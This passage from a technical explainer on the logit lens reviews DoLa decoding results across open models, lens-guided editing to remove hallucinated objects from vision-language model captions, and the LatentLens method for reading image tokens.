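| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
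| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

Only the original Llama 7B clearly improved on both tests. Da Silva and colleagues tried several settings for each model and reported the highest-scoring one, which should make DoLa look better than it is. The comparison covers only multiple-choice tests, so DoLa might still help when a model writes its own answers.

Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues added up the raw log-ratios of an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour longer or shorter answers. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability that goes to true answers, Llama 7B scored 0.41 without DoLa and a published 0.64 with it, which correct scoring lowered to 0.52.

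Da Silva and colleagues also used the logit lens to see why the method failed. In the models they examined, the probabilities of true and false answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. This is the second case in the Australian example, where dividing by the early reading cannot separate the two answers.

Early logit-lens readings may add to the problem, because many of them are close to noise and DoLa divides by them. If the lens happened to give "Sydney" 0.05% and "Canberra" 0.1%, DoLa would raise "Sydney", the wrong answer, from 53% to 70% of the two answers' combined probability. A tuned lens would remove some of this noise, but it could not create a difference between true and false answers that the early layers lack.

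The results here do not justify using the lens, except perhaps on Llama 7B. A better choice of layer probably would not have helped, since Da Silva and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and saw little effect. A direction learned from examples looks more promising. The steering method of Xenos and colleagues made Gemma 2 9B's answers more truthful and informative, although on a different test.

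### Removing objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, a small network converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the prompt. The converted vectors are called image tokens and, like words, have hidden states at every layer. A common fault is hallucination, in which the model describes objects that are not in the picture.

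Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to find hallucinated objects and then removed them. They worked with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP.

1. Apply the logit lens to every image token at every layer, and take the highest probability that an object's name reaches anywhere. This is the model's internal confidence in the object.
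2. Treat the object as hallucinated if the confidence is below 0.1 in LLaVA or 0.2 in InstructBLIP.
3. Run the object's name through the language model as text, and save the hidden state $t$ at its last token.
4. Project $t$ out of the hidden state of every image token that has a positive dot product with it, multiplying the amount subtracted by a strength $\alpha$. Then let the model write its caption.

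Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. Setting it to 1 would project out the component along $t$ exactly. A value of 3.5 reverses that component and makes it 2.5 times as long, so the edit pushes the image tokens away from the object. Even higher values made the captions nonsensical.

The direction $t$ comes from a model that has just processed "hot dog", so it represents the whole name instead of a prediction that "hot" comes next. Using $t$ instead of a lens vector therefore avoids both the lens vector's bias towards upcoming words and its difficulty with names of several tokens.

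On 500 test images, the lens-guided edit reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%) and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA (23.8%). The baseline is unedited captions from beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the best. This baseline is suitable because the edited models also used beam search, but it produced more hallucinated objects than greedy decoding, against which the reductions are about 18% and 17%. OPERA, an earlier method that penalises suspicious attention patterns during decoding, left 472 and 462 hallucinated objects, so the lens-guided edit was clearly better on InstructBLIP and slightly better on LLaVA.

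Internal confidence, read with the lens, separated real objects from hallucinated ones better than the probability the model gave the object's name when writing it. Average precision, a measure of this separation, was 47% higher in InstructBLIP and 22% higher in LLaVA. The readings also tended to peak at the patches where the object was visible. Jiang and colleagues used the readings to outline objects about as accurately as an existing method that relies on the image encoder.

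It is less clear how much the edit needs a good detector. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove objects one at a time, using human annotations to tell real ones from hallucinated ones. The edit removed 83% to 86% of the hallucinated objects but only 7% to 16% of the real ones. Wrongly flagging a real object therefore does little harm, and Jiang and colleagues set their thresholds accordingly. Subtracting every object in the caption, without using the lens to choose among them, might have worked almost as well.

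Removal rates may differ because the model has lower confidence in hallucinated objects, so almost any disturbance might drop them from the caption. Subtracting the direction of an unrelated word, scaled to the same length, would show whether the edit depends on using the object's own name.

### How well a lens reads image tokens

In later work, *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the readings themselves. They argue that an image token should be compared with words in context rather than with the fixed vectors of the vocabulary. Their method runs about 3 million image captions through the language model and stores the hidden states of the words at several layers. For each image token, it finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and sentences. For example, a patch showing a church tower gave "large tower with clocks".

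GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch, its surroundings or the whole image. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance).

| Method | What it compares the image token with | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | hidden states of words in captions | 68% |
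| Embedding lens | the model's input vectors | 32% |
| Logit lens | the model's unembedding vectors | 24% |

The figures are averages over 15 vision-language models and several layers of each. The logit lens did much better in the late layers of some models, reaching 60–80% in those built on OLMo. The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens, which is unsurprising, since the next token has little to do with what most patches show.

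Pictures of text make the logit lens's output bias visible. At an image token that shows the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", as in "couches" and "couch potato".

The logit lens could still detect hallucinations because Jiang and colleagues needed only one readable token. They looked for one named object and took the highest reading from 576 image tokens in LLaVA. If each token had an independent 24% chance of being readable, an object covering ten tokens would have a 94% chance of being readable in at least one, compared with 24% for an object covering a single token. This detector is therefore most likely to mistake a real object for a hallucination when the object is small.

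Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens on models including LLaVA 1.5 7B, where it made more than half of the image tokens interpretable, so it might find small objects that the logit lens misses. It takes more setup than the logit lens, with about two hours of computing on a graphics processor and 26 gigabytes of storage per language model. A random 1% of the stored states took up about 250 megabytes and worked nearly as well (67% of tokens interpretable against 72%, in the three models used for this test).

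In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported a fault in LatentLens. In three of the models, a few stored states had become the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension separately fixed this and brought the share of interpretable tokens to roughly 50–80% at all layers. Anyone who uses such readings to choose an edit should first check that they change when the image does.

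The method may also help choose the direction of the edit. Image tokens in the first layers most resembled text states from the middle of the model, often layers 8 to 16, so an edit to image tokens in those first layers might work better with a direction from a middle layer. The best settings Jiang and colleagues found do not follow this pattern, since both models did best with a text state from one or two layers after the edited one. Similarity between states also does not prove that an edit along them will work. Krojer and colleagues name hallucinations as a promising application, but they have not studied whether the readings affect what a model writes.
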